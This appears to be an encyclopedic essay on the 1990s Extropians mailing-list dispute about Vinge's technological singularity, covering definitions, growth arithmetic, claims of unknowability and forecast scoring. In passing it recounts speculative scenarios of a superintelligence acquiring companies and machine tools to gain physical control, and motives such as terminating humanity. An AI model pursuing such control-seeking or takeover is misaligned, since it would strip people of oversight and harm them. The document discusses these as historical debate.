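# Quantitative and qualitative forecasts of the technological singularity: the transhumanist dispute and the charge of religion

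## The people, the mailing list and the meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a transformation, hoped for or feared, that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In the 1990s, writers on an email list called Extropians disagreed about how much anyone could predict about it. Some thought superhuman minds would make the future impossible for humans to predict. Others, above all the economist Robin Hanson, thought economic theory and the record of past growth could still help people predict some of it. Critics compared both views to religion. The labels "qualitative" and "quantitative" for the two approaches came later and fit some of the participants badly.

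### The Extropians and their list

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The title was coined as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The two then founded the Extropy Institute, which *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates to 1992 and the Lifeboat Foundation dates to 1990. Extropians were one branch of transhumanism, the movement that wants people to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Their interests included life extension, freezing the dead and electronic money, and their politics were at first plainly libertarian. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

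*Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) dates the start of the email list to 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years, or roughly 45 a day. Much of the dispute therefore survives as quick replies to other quick replies. Bostrom concedes that the quality varied a great deal, but judges the best exchanges well ahead of what was then in print. In May 1998, *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (More, 1998) announced a separate list for institute members. The original stayed open to everyone, including opponents of the movement.

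Most of the argument concerned the version of the singularity put forward by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University and a well-known science-fiction writer. Hanson held a health policy post at Berkeley in 1998. More, who ran the institute, had moved from England to California, where he took up doctoral work in philosophy. Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism a more academic footing. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden, Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on encryption software, and Eugene Leitl was a chemist by training. Damien Sullivan argued mostly from the theory of computation. Dan Clemmensen called himself a "radical singulatarian" and had high hopes for Moore's law, the observation that computer hardware improves at a steady exponential pace.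 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the singularity's most fervent advocate on the list, later worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Vinge's essay and Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge had been talking about a singularity since the 1980s. He wrote the text that everyone argued over, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for a NASA symposium held on 30 and 31 March of that year. A magazine published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that winter.

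Its central claim was that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it by themselves, or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and machines might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly.

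Vinge expected rapid change once machines surpassed human intelligence. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can try out a plan in their heads first and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials at far higher speed would open a similar gap above humans, and could use their advantage to build still more capable successors in even less time. Beyond that point he saw an "opaque wall across the future". The essay also allowed that the runaway might never start, because progress would level off early in the 21st century if nobody managed to automate the design of new hardware.

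The idea of a runaway was older. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge credited Good with the essence of the runaway but thought he had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history by the 1950s. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress getting ever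 faster, while Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity.

### The discussion of 1998

By 1998 the singularity had been the topic of thousands of conversations, but Hanson thought very few had stayed on one question long enough to test it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes his remedy, which was to invite 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. Commentaries were limited to 1,500 words, as Hanson had told the list that August in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998). The invitations went well beyond the Extropians, to Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian, among others. None of these four sent a commentary.

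Thirteen people did: the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the Australian author Damien Broderick, Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Vinge answered each of them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the list.

Hanson's attempt to fix attention on one claim half failed, as he admitted. In his replies, Vinge reduced the idea to two points, that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for some years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He repeated these points to the list on 16 September and added that they left the shape of the later world quite open. Hanson replied half an hour later. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues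 (1998), he gives up the attempt, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans, while Vinge left his dramatic opinions about timing and speed outside the concept and did not defend them. The complaint has some force, because a claim about how understandable things will be is harder to prove wrong than a claim about timing, which can fail on a known date.

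### What the word meant

The word "singularity" caused part of the trouble. Vinge borrowed it from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Vinge never meant that anything would become infinite, and called that suggestion probably the term's greatest weakness. The word still confused newcomers. In July 1998 Bryan Moss asked the list which singularity people meant: population growth running off to infinity, computers speeding up the design of computers, a superintelligence (an "SI" in the list's shorthand) waking up in the internet, or the point past which nobody can predict. Clemmensen (1998) replied in *Re: The Singularity*, defending something in nearly all of these meanings.

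Bostrom's commentary separated three ideas. *Superintelligence* is the creation of minds more capable than human ones. *Verticality* is technological progress so fast that its curve looks like a vertical line. *Unpredictability* means that nobody can know much beforehand about what follows. Vinge appeared to believe all three. Bostrom wanted to know which of them the word required, and whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true and the third failed.

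Sandberg had divided the meanings differently. In his *transcension*, people become something more than human. The *inflexion point* is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down. The *prediction horizon* is the date after which the world becomes too strange to foresee, which is close to Bostrom's unpredictability.

One imaginary town is enough to pull these apart. Suppose its laboratory builds a machine that outthinks every living mathematician but needs a month and a power station for each thought. That is superintelligence, and life outside the laboratory goes on as before. Now take the machine away and give the town factories, designed by ordinary engineers, that copy themselves every month. Output goes vertical with no superior mind anywhere, and a child with a calculator can predict next spring's total. When the factories run short of metal and growth slackens, the town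 passes its inflexion point, though nobody in it has become more than human. Remove the factories as well and start a civil war whose outcome no one can guess: the town now has a prediction horizon and nothing else. Transcension needs only a single resident who becomes an upload, a software copy of a particular brain, and then enlarges that mind well past the human range while the town's economy ticks along unchanged. (Transcension is the least separable of the six, since Sandberg's version made the transformed beings unknowable too.)

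In September 1997 Clemmensen defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that, by this definition, the singularity would not occur for anyone who found a way to make one meaningful prediction, even if computing power were exploding. Bostrom proposed calling Clemmensen's notion "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion in computing power, but the proposal did not catch on. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, with three main clusters: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence.

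The speed of the transition is a separate question. A *hard takeoff* is a very fast transition to a world shaped by superhuman intelligence. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested it might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. A *soft takeoff* takes years, and people might still disagree afterwards about when it began.

### Doubling times and two kinds of growth

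Putting a date on the singularity requires a few ideas about growth. The *doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Under *exponential growth* the percentage rate is constant, so the doubling time is too. At a continuous 1% a year, it is about 69 years. Under *hyperbolic growth* the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

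Sandberg gives a single equation that covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. The level of knowledge or output, X, grows at the speed g × X^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps in making more. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and hyperbolic for any φ above 1. In the table, two quantities start at size 1 and initially grow at 1% a year, with φ equal to 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

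| Year | Exponential: size | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: yearly growth rate | Hyperbolic: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2 | 2% | 35 years |
| 75 | 2.1 | 4 | 4% | 17 years |
| 90 | 2.5 | 10 | 10% | 7 years |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 | 100% | 8 months |
| 100 | 2.7 | infinite | – | – |

For the first fifty years, an observer with imperfect data could easily mistake one for the other. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the second equation must stop applying by year 100. Sandberg's inflexion point belongs to a third pattern, the S-shaped *logistic* curve, which looks exponential at first, grows fastest at half its final height, and then flattens out.

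Exponential growth has no special date built into it, so a forecaster has to supply a threshold. In the Extropians' own FAQ, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues used the raw power of a human brain, which they put at 50,000 times that of the computers one could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring an engineer. They assumed that price-performance doubled every two years. Sixteen doublings give a factor of about 65,000 and take 32 years, which leads to 2030, a little before the FAQ's "most common guess" of 2035.

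These estimates depend on the doubling time and the threshold. Clemmensen expected Moore's law to multiply computer capability by a million in twenty years, which implies doubling every year. Doubling every two years, as the FAQ assumed, would multiply it by about a thousand. The threshold was even less certain. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought the hardware might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. With a two-year doubling time, the first gap would close in 20 years and the second in about 66.

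### Why the two camps are not tidy

People who held the *unknowability claim*, that humans cannot usefully predict what happens once superhuman intelligence exists, also made quantitative arguments. Vinge, the claim's best-known defender, derived a 25-year forecast window from hardware trends. Clemmensen defined the singularity by the failure of prediction and then argued for it by extrapolating Moore's law.

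Yudkowsky used arithmetic to argue for a runaway. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. In 1998 he shared Vinge's guess of 2005 to 2030, had "Singularity 2005" printed on T-shirts as a target, and said he would have given a 5% chance of a singularity when an experimental AI program called EURISKO ran. He wrote that he could not model the outcome.

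A person can consistently estimate when the singularity will arrive without knowing what will follow it. Both sides calculated the approach to the singularity and disagreed mainly about what lay beyond it, so their dispute was not simply one of quantitative against qualitative forecasting. Even on what lay beyond, they did not divide neatly by method. Hanson wanted *analytic forecasts*, which a model derives from stated assumptions, and built growth models to supply them. Bostrom and More also thought something could be said about the future after superintelligence, but their 1998 commentaries argued from motives, institutions and physical limits, without a growth model.

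## The claim that superhuman minds make the future unknowable

People who called the future after superhuman intelligence unknowable were making at least four different claims, and the same person could switch from one to another within a week.

The boldest version of the claim is that nobody can know anything about the future after superhuman minds appear. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Nielsen quoted in 1998, Vinge called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". Leitl went as far on the list that July, writing that he was certain of nothing about a superintelligence, not even that Darwin still applied to it. But when Hanson asked what he meant, Leitl agreed that one can safely exclude whatever breaks the laws of physics, though he thought this excluded little.

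A more careful claim, which Clemmensen defended, lets physics rule things out but holds that nobody can defend a probability for anything that remains.

Others believed that prediction works tolerably until the first SI appears, then hits a wall and becomes especially hard. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, described the last weeks before the wall in detail. A partnership of people and computers on the internet would optimise its own software within a few hours. It would then gain control of suitable companies and have them build automated machine tools, which would take a planner of merely human ability between a few days and three weeks. Clemmensen declared the phase after that impossible to predict. The position of such a wall depends on the observer. Michael Lorrey, another list member, argued that it recedes as people grow more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it.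 Leitl thought that a person who went through the singularity would notice only that life had become more hectic, while anyone who stayed behind would find the result incomprehensible. Hanson saw no wall, because knowledge of the future improves gradually and there is no point at which it suddenly drops to nothing.

In 1998 Vinge settled on the mildest claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Prediction does not always require understanding. Without knowing what a person is, a goldfish can learn to expect food when its owner approaches the tank. Bostrom's commentary drew the same distinction using the example of a universe rearranged to hold as much pleasure as possible. People today might foresee that goal without being able to work out which physical structure would achieve it or imagine how the experiences would feel.

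### Clemmensen's argument from motives

Hanson wanted to know why nobody could assign a probability to an SI's actions. In his answer of 16 July 1998, Clemmensen began by admitting that his statement was false as it stood, since anyone can pick a number between 0 and 1. He meant that he knew no reasonable way to defend any particular number. His reasoning, laid out in steps, was this:

1. An SI will be vastly more intelligent than humans.
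2. Humans may therefore be unable to comprehend its motives, let alone predict them.
3. It will be so intelligent that only the laws of physics limit its actions.
4. It will choose among the possible actions according to its motives.
5. Humans can examine some of the possible scenarios, but they cannot list them all and have no rational method for weighing one against another.
6. So nobody can defend a probability for any action that physics allows.

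He illustrated the difficulty with seven motives an SI might have and an action that might follow from each.

| What the SI wants or decides | What it does |
|---|---|
| To maximise its intelligence quickly | Turns the mass of the solar system into a computer |
| To maximise intellectual diversity | Uploads everybody by force and starts "GP" (presumably genetic programming) on the copies |
| To maximise its power in the long term | Sends self-replicating probes in all directions |
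| To die | Terminates itself |
| That SIs are a bad thing | Terminates itself and humanity |
| To see the end of the universe as soon as possible | Keeps accelerating itself, so that less time passes for it than for the universe |
| That humanity is wonderful as it is | Hides, and suppresses all other SIs and the research that leads to them |

A forecaster would need the probability of each motive and the probability of each action given each motive. The probability of an action is the sum of P(motive) × P(action given motive) over all the motives. Clemmensen asked how anyone could estimate either set of probabilities. For "extra credit" he asked whether the human concepts of motive and action apply to an SI at all. If they do not, his own argument is weakened too, since it assumes that an SI acts on its motives.

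Clemmensen had already made a shorter version of the argument in 1996, using the example of an SI that turns the Sun into a neutron star because a computer made of neutrons might run a million to a billion times faster. But he found it hard to follow his own rule in that paper. His account of the last weeks before the wall includes a forecast based on motives, in which the young SI acquires companies and machine tools because it may feel hampered without physical control of matter. The forecast is plausible, since control of matter would help with every goal in the table except perhaps the wish to die. Someone who doesn't know an SI's goal can therefore still make a reasonable guess about what it will try to get first.

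### Goldfish, insects and general minds

The argument that greater intelligence would bring incomprehensible motives relies on a comparison with animals. Vinge liked to use the goldfish. In a 2008 interview published by Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He did not think speed alone would open such a gap, and had asked whether a thousand years of life as a speeded-up dog would add up to any human insight. He distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind that runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind of a profoundly different kind, and the claim of unknowability is mainly about the strong form.

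Finney worked through the comparison using insects. They probably understand nothing, but each has a simple working model of its surroundings built into its behaviour, and he asked how well that model works around people. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people who approach it want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without understanding human thought at all. People might likewise reach some simple and correct conclusions about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

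This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be known, but it is less reassuring about the forecasts people would most want to make. Lice and fleas adapted to living with humans over a very long time, as those that behaved wrongly died, whereas humanity would meet its first SI without any such selection. The butterfly is a better example for Finney, because its rule about large animals is older than humanity and still worked when humans appeared. Even so, a model of the world that predates humans can miss new dangers from them, as the cockroach's did with insecticide.

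Hanson questioned the comparison in his commentary because it assumes a single ladder of intelligence on which no creature can make any sense of one much higher up. Theories of language, logic and computation instead distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of ideas. Goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans became general thinkers when they acquired language. Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw no reason why people could not learn them, and he pointed to how much researchers had found out about quantum computers in a few years. One person also does not have to understand everything. Sullivan remarked on the list that companies manage to build Boeing 747s, although no single person is supposed to understand one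 completely.

Sullivan's commentary described the same threshold in terms of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and many people seem able to act as universal computers. The difference between a human and a superhuman would then be like that between an old computer and a new one. Humans would already be above the real difference in kind, which is like the one between a wristwatch and any computer. Sullivan concluded that a broad-minded person could understand whatever a superhuman mind did, "given time and data".

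Retracing a machine's reasoning step by step would take people too long to be useful for forecasting. Someone who performs one step a second would need about 32 million years to retrace one second's work by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second. Sullivan himself allowed for a similar problem, that beings who think a thousand times faster than humans might overwhelm them, though he thought this neither inevitable nor entirely likely. Hanson's argument has a similar gap. It gives good reason to think that people could follow an SI's explanation of itself, but forecasters have to work before an SI exists, and an SI might not care to explain itself.

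Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could settle the question by "battling analogies". He thought unknowability could be a philosophical argument or a fact about how particular minds work, and that a useful debate needed a specific AI design. In 1998 nobody could produce a design known to lead to superhuman intelligence, so people kept using analogies to animals.

### Guessing what an SI would want

People might be able to guess an SI's aims even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Hanson asked why Clemmensen tied motives so closely to intelligence. Hanson thought that a more intelligent creature finds better means to its ends, but that the ends themselves need not change much. He suggested predicting those ends from selection and legacy. Creatures that want to spread will tend to outnumber those that do not, and the descendants of present creatures will probably keep many of their motives in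 a translated form. Both considerations favour the SI that sends out probes over the one that wants to die. Hanson allowed that intelligence might change motives in one way, by leading creatures to unify their jumble of inherited preferences under simpler principles.

Clemmensen replied that human motives are much more complicated than those of ants, so a superintelligence's would be even more complicated. Selection needs a population that reproduces with variation, but he expected only the first superintelligence to matter to humanity. He also argued that it would control its own motives and could discard the inherited ones. He then acknowledged that, by his own rules, he could not give a probability either way.

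He was right that selection cannot act on a single SI that never copies itself. Bostrom also suspected that there might be no independent competitors. But expecting only one SI is itself a forecast about the world after the singularity, and it rules out many possible futures.

Bostrom tried to infer the first superintelligence's motives from the people who build it. They can influence its values, or may even become superintelligent themselves, and its technology will then let it reshape the world to suit those values. So a forecaster should try to find out what the builders will value, an idea he developed into what he called the "track hypothesis". He thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and adopt a worthier goal, since that tendency is at most a feature of human psychology. A superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches,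 though it is hard to see why anyone would choose to build one like that.

This answers the point about self-control fairly well. A mind that considers changing its most basic goals can judge the change only by its present goals, so being able to rewrite them gives it no reason to do so. The builders' competence is a bigger problem. Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with values nobody intended, and a forecaster who knew exactly what the builders wanted could then predict very little.

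### Evolution, physics and game theory

Yudkowsky's commentary attacked the assumptions that people unknowingly carry over into the world after the singularity. He argued that whatever seems normal to humans ultimately comes from evolution, human-scale physics or game theory among mortals, and that none of these would survive. A superintelligence could override the results of evolution. Ordinary physical objects waste computing power. A basketball in flight, for example, uses septillions of particles to trace one simple curve, and a superintelligence would rather simulate the ball and use its matter for computing. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent. His answer to what life would be like after the singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

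The basketball example does little to support his argument. A superintelligence that takes the ball apart to compute with it is using physics, and physics still limits what it can compute. The example also assumes that the superintelligence would want the computing power. Evolution and game theory are harder to judge, because both depend largely on whether there will be one superhuman agent or several. If several competed, Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable.

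In his commentary, Nielsen asked how much physics alone can rule out. Special relativity implies that a faster-than-light signal would allow communication with the past, which is one reason to think such signals are impossible. An SI on Earth could therefore do nothing to the nearest star for about four years, whatever its motives. Physicists can also find new limits in old theories. In 1982 two groups used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

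Nielsen took another limit from a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a highly compressed description of it. If each part of the circuit has a 300-bit address, the circuit can have 2<sup>300</sup> parts (about 10<sup>90</sup>), which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for some of these circuits, but computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer, however intelligent the program it runs, can solve the problem efficiently in general.

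So if only physics limits an SI, we already know a good deal about it. Nielsen admitted that these limits are not the most interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about later social, political and economic institutions. More denied that physics would be the only limit. He expected an SI to need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and so to work mostly at their pace. Vinge thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people they had left behind. The strength of More's limit therefore depends on how long an SI would need human help.

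### Weighing futures without an established method

The rest of Clemmensen's argument is that nobody has a rational way to weigh the futures that physics allows. Hanson pointed out that Clemmensen probably could not calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people can. Clemmensen answered that he could look up the method or ask an expert and then check the result himself, but that there was no literature on the psychology of SIs and no expert to consult.

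Hanson thought this asked for too much, since only a tiny part of what people know takes the form of equations derived from first principles. He argued that experts on banking or art already know things that will be relevant to those fields after the singularity. He also offered a paper of his that derived mathematical predictions about how colonists would spread through the universe. Clemmensen praised the paper but questioned its assumptions, chiefly that SIs would want to expand and that there would be more than one. He suggested that an SI might discover by introspection that all SIs will want to merge. He thought banking was probably irrelevant to a single SI, and that its art might mean no more to humans than human art means to chimpanzees. He also warned against trusting humanity's vast stock of insight, which in the past had produced a consensus behind Christianity, communism and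 Freudian psychology. Leitl added that most old predictions now look ludicrous, and that people at the time could not have picked out the few good ones.

These are fair warnings against confidence, but they do not show that every possible future should be treated the same, and Clemmensen was not consistent about this. On 17 July he referred to "our uniform probability distribution" over the possible futures, which is a definite set of odds and needs a defence like any other. If his seven motives are equally likely, the two that lead the SI to destroy itself have a combined probability of 2 in 7, or 29%. If the wish for greater intelligence is divided into separate wishes for speed, memory and insight, the list has nine equally likely motives and the probability of the same two falls to 2 in 9, or 22%, although nobody has learned anything new about SIs.

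Clemmensen was safer when he said that no number is defensible, but a forecast can be useful even when nobody can defend an exact number. Nielsen described prediction as assigning unequal probabilities to different outcomes. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain of the result, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole. Similarly, if Hanson's points about selection and legacy have any force, an SI that spreads into space is more likely than one that kills itself. Clemmensen had a point, though, because Hanson's points don't establish how much more likely it is. On 20 September, Mitchell Porter mocked the problem by announcing that he had discovered the truth about the singularity by flipping a coin, which had come up in favour of SIs being incomprehensible.

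### Whether there is any reason to steer

Bostrom also had a practical objection. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well. To prefer one course of action, a person has to believe that it makes a good outcome more likely than an alternative would. If people could not anticipate how present choices would affect the later world, they would have no grounds for preferring a careful project to a reckless one. This does not prove that the future is knowable, since a true claim can have unwelcome consequences, but it makes it awkward to recommend a plan while believing that the future is totally unknowable.

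Clemmensen came close to accepting the consequence. In 1996 he called it futile to try to build a "good" SI, because it would turn out good or bad regardless of anyone's efforts. He recommended haste, arguing that if the SI is bad, delay will probably achieve nothing, and if it is good, delay deprives the people who die in the meantime of its benefits. The argument is clever because it does not require a probability for either case. But it gives no value to the years before a bad SI, when a ten-year delay would have given most of the roughly six billion people then alive another ten years of life. It also depends on the claim that human effort makes no difference to how an SI turns out, which is itself a forecast about SIs and cannot be defended if no such forecast can be.

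Yudkowsky had a similar difficulty, because he predicted the motives of minds that he said he could not model. He refused to describe life after the singularity, yet he answered "Yes" when he asked himself whether it would be good. He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. He granted that he could not be sure, and that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality turned out to be arbitrary.

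Leitl worried about the opposite mistake and thought forecasts across decades of dramatic growth were dangerous because they gave people the illusion that they could plan sensibly. He preferred to plan on the assumption that he could predict less and less far ahead, though he had little hope that this would help him. Vinge wanted people to try to influence the outcome even though they could not foresee it well. In his 1993 essay, he compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and has some freedom over how it starts, though it may not be clear which nudge is right. His position is consistent only if the later world is hard to foresee rather than completely unknowable, because people would otherwise have no reason to choose one nudge over another.

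### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

Vinge noticed that the 1998 commentators objected most often to the claim that the future would be unknowable. In his earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a mind equal to a human's.

Vinge conceded a good deal. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found it increasingly plausible to picture superhumans in a more level-headed way, with a self-aware part that might be no deeper than a human and a vast amount of unconscious processing underneath. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which is fairly easy to imagine. Vinge had once suggested that superhumans could attain any goal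 humans could state and objectively measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples. He also told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" stopped intelligent people from thinking further. Sandberg compared this habit to invoking the will of God. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be a matter of life and death. He enclosed a scenario he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996 and jokingly called it one "possible flavor of unknowability".

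Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, no longer thought Vinge meant "unknowable" literally, and found little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable". He granted that future minds might have styles of cognition radically different from human ones. But he thought they still disagreed about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that humanity's descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years, whereas Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

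Yet Vinge had not abandoned the strong claim, which he said his intuition still supported. On 19 September he told the list that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He agreed with other posters that somebody who became greater than human would see a horizon that kept moving, but he preferred "singularity" because he doubted that such a person would remain the same person. He thought it would be odd, for example, to describe a child as an embryo that had passed a horizon. He also had doubts because, if some of the linked processes in a computer system had human-level minds of their own, it would be hard to say where one self ended and another began.

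This is a reason to expect that people would find superhuman life strange, but it falls well short of showing that they could predict nothing about it. Vinge nevertheless kept making the stronger claim. After he retired from teaching, he told Blaschke in an interview that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before the singularity. In a 2008 interview with Orban, he said he believed more firmly than most people that nobody can see past the event horizon. He added that what humanity does still affects the outcome, especially if the transition takes years.

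## What it means for one forecast to beat another

In most of the argument about unknowability, no one said what would count as knowing something about the world after a singularity. Hanson proposed a test in July 1998 by asking Leitl whether the forecasts he could make about 2098 were, on average, no more accurate than those an ancestor of his might have made about it in 1898. Anyone who expects a singularity before 2098 and thinks the world after it is completely unknowable has to answer that the extra century of learning makes the forecasts no more accurate.

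### The comparison with 1898

Leitl replied "Essentially, yes", as long as 2098 falls after the singularity. The one exception he allowed was that progress might "saturate", meaning that some trend would begin to lag behind the straight line it had followed on a logarithmic plot. Hanson's predictions might then turn out to be accurate.

On 17 July Hanson answered that a forecaster only has to give a higher probability to whatever turns out to be true, and does not need to rule anything out. He named six quantities and asked what probabilities his ancestor would have given to their possible values. Leitl went through the list the next day.

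| Hanson's quantity, for 2098 | Leitl's answer |
|---|---|
| Number of the ancestor's human descendants | Anything from zero to an absurdly high number, if "number", "human" and "individual" still mean something |
| Their median physical mass | No idea how many persons fit into a glass of water, or whether mass will still have a meaning |
| Their median age at death | "Death? What's that?" |
| Median number of immediate descendants each one has | Depends on whether identity and spacetime still exist |
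| Median distance between their homes and the ancestor's | Doubts about both "distance" and "live" |
| Their most common religion | "Religion?" |

Leitl admitted that he was being deliberately unhelpful and that he leaned towards more conservative scenarios. While explaining that he could not forecast anybody's mass, he said that people would certainly be able to build molecular circuitry by 2098, then noticed that this was a forecast and asked everyone to forget it.

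To allow for his doubts about the words, a forecaster can add one more outcome to each question, that the question no longer makes sense, and give it a probability like any other. Hanson's ancestor in 1898 would presumably have given that outcome almost no probability, while Leitl in 1998 would have given it a good deal.

Hanson thought that if his probabilities differed at all from his ancestor's, his forecasts should be better, "assuming I'm rational". He thought this would hold even if becoming aware of more possibilities had made his distribution broader than his ancestor's.

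Clemmensen had already granted that better physics lets people rule out more possibilities. He had also excused Maxwell and Mark Twain for expecting human culture to last until 2098, since the curve leading to a singularity was much harder to see in their day. But he called Hanson's new argument "True, but not very helpful." Twain would have spread his probabilities over human futures and ignored the rest, while Clemmensen and Leitl spread theirs over everything that physics allows. Clemmensen agreed that this made their prediction better than Twain's, but he did not think they deserved much credit for it or that it helped anyone refine the distribution further.

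### Scoring the two forecasts

We can use arithmetic to help decide which of two forecasts is better. A common way to grade a forecast is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain of the right answer scores 0. Any other forecast scores below 0, and a confident mistake scores far lower than a hesitant one.

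The second quantity on Hanson's list can be reduced to two outcomes. Either the median descendant has an ordinary human mass in 2098, or something else is true. Hanson gave no figures, so we will assume that the 1898 forecaster gives ordinary mass a 99% probability and the 1998 forecaster gives it 60%.

| Forecast | Score if mass is ordinary | Score if it is not | Expected score by the 1998 odds | Expected score by the 1898 odds |
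|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 (99% and 1%) | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 | −0.06 |
| 1998 (60% and 40%) | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | −0.51 |

An expected score weights each possible score by its probability. Under the 1998 odds, the older forecast's expected score is 0.6 × (−0.01) + 0.4 × (−4.61), or −1.85, and the newer one's is 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.4 × (−0.92), or −0.67, which is better. The newer forecast would also have a better expected score than any other pair of probabilities, because people who use this score and judge by their own odds always expect their own forecast to do best. This justifies Hanson's claim that *any* difference is enough.

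The last column undermines the guarantee. Under the 1898 odds, the older forecast has an expected score of −0.06 and the newer one −0.51, so the older forecast is expected to win too. Someone who accepts neither set of odds has to estimate how likely ordinary mass is. The newer forecast has the better expected score if that probability is below about 88%, and the older one does if it is above.

Hanson also slightly overstated his claim when he wrote that he would be more likely to give the right answer a higher probability. In this example, the 1998 forecaster gives the truth the higher probability only if mass is not ordinary, and he puts the chance of that at 40%. He expects to score slightly worse than the ancestor three times in five, but better on average because the ancestor scores much worse when mass is not ordinary.

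Most of Hanson's claim holds if his phrase about being rational means that his odds differ from his ancestor's because he has learned something. Suppose the ancestor hears that a descendant will keep all the evidence of 1898, add another hundred years of it, and reason correctly from the same starting assumptions. Without knowing what the new evidence will be, the ancestor should expect this descendant to score at least as well as he does, and better if the evidence has any bearing on the question. He should not assume this if the descendant's opinion changes because of fashion or wishful thinking.

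The issue was whether anyone had learned anything relevant since 1898. Clemmensen believed that people had learned only that a singularity was likely. But in the example, learning that would be enough to move the forecaster from 99% to 60%, which improves the expected score by more than a point when calculated with the newer odds. Clemmensen could reasonably find this unimpressive, but he could not also agree with Leitl's "Essentially, yes".

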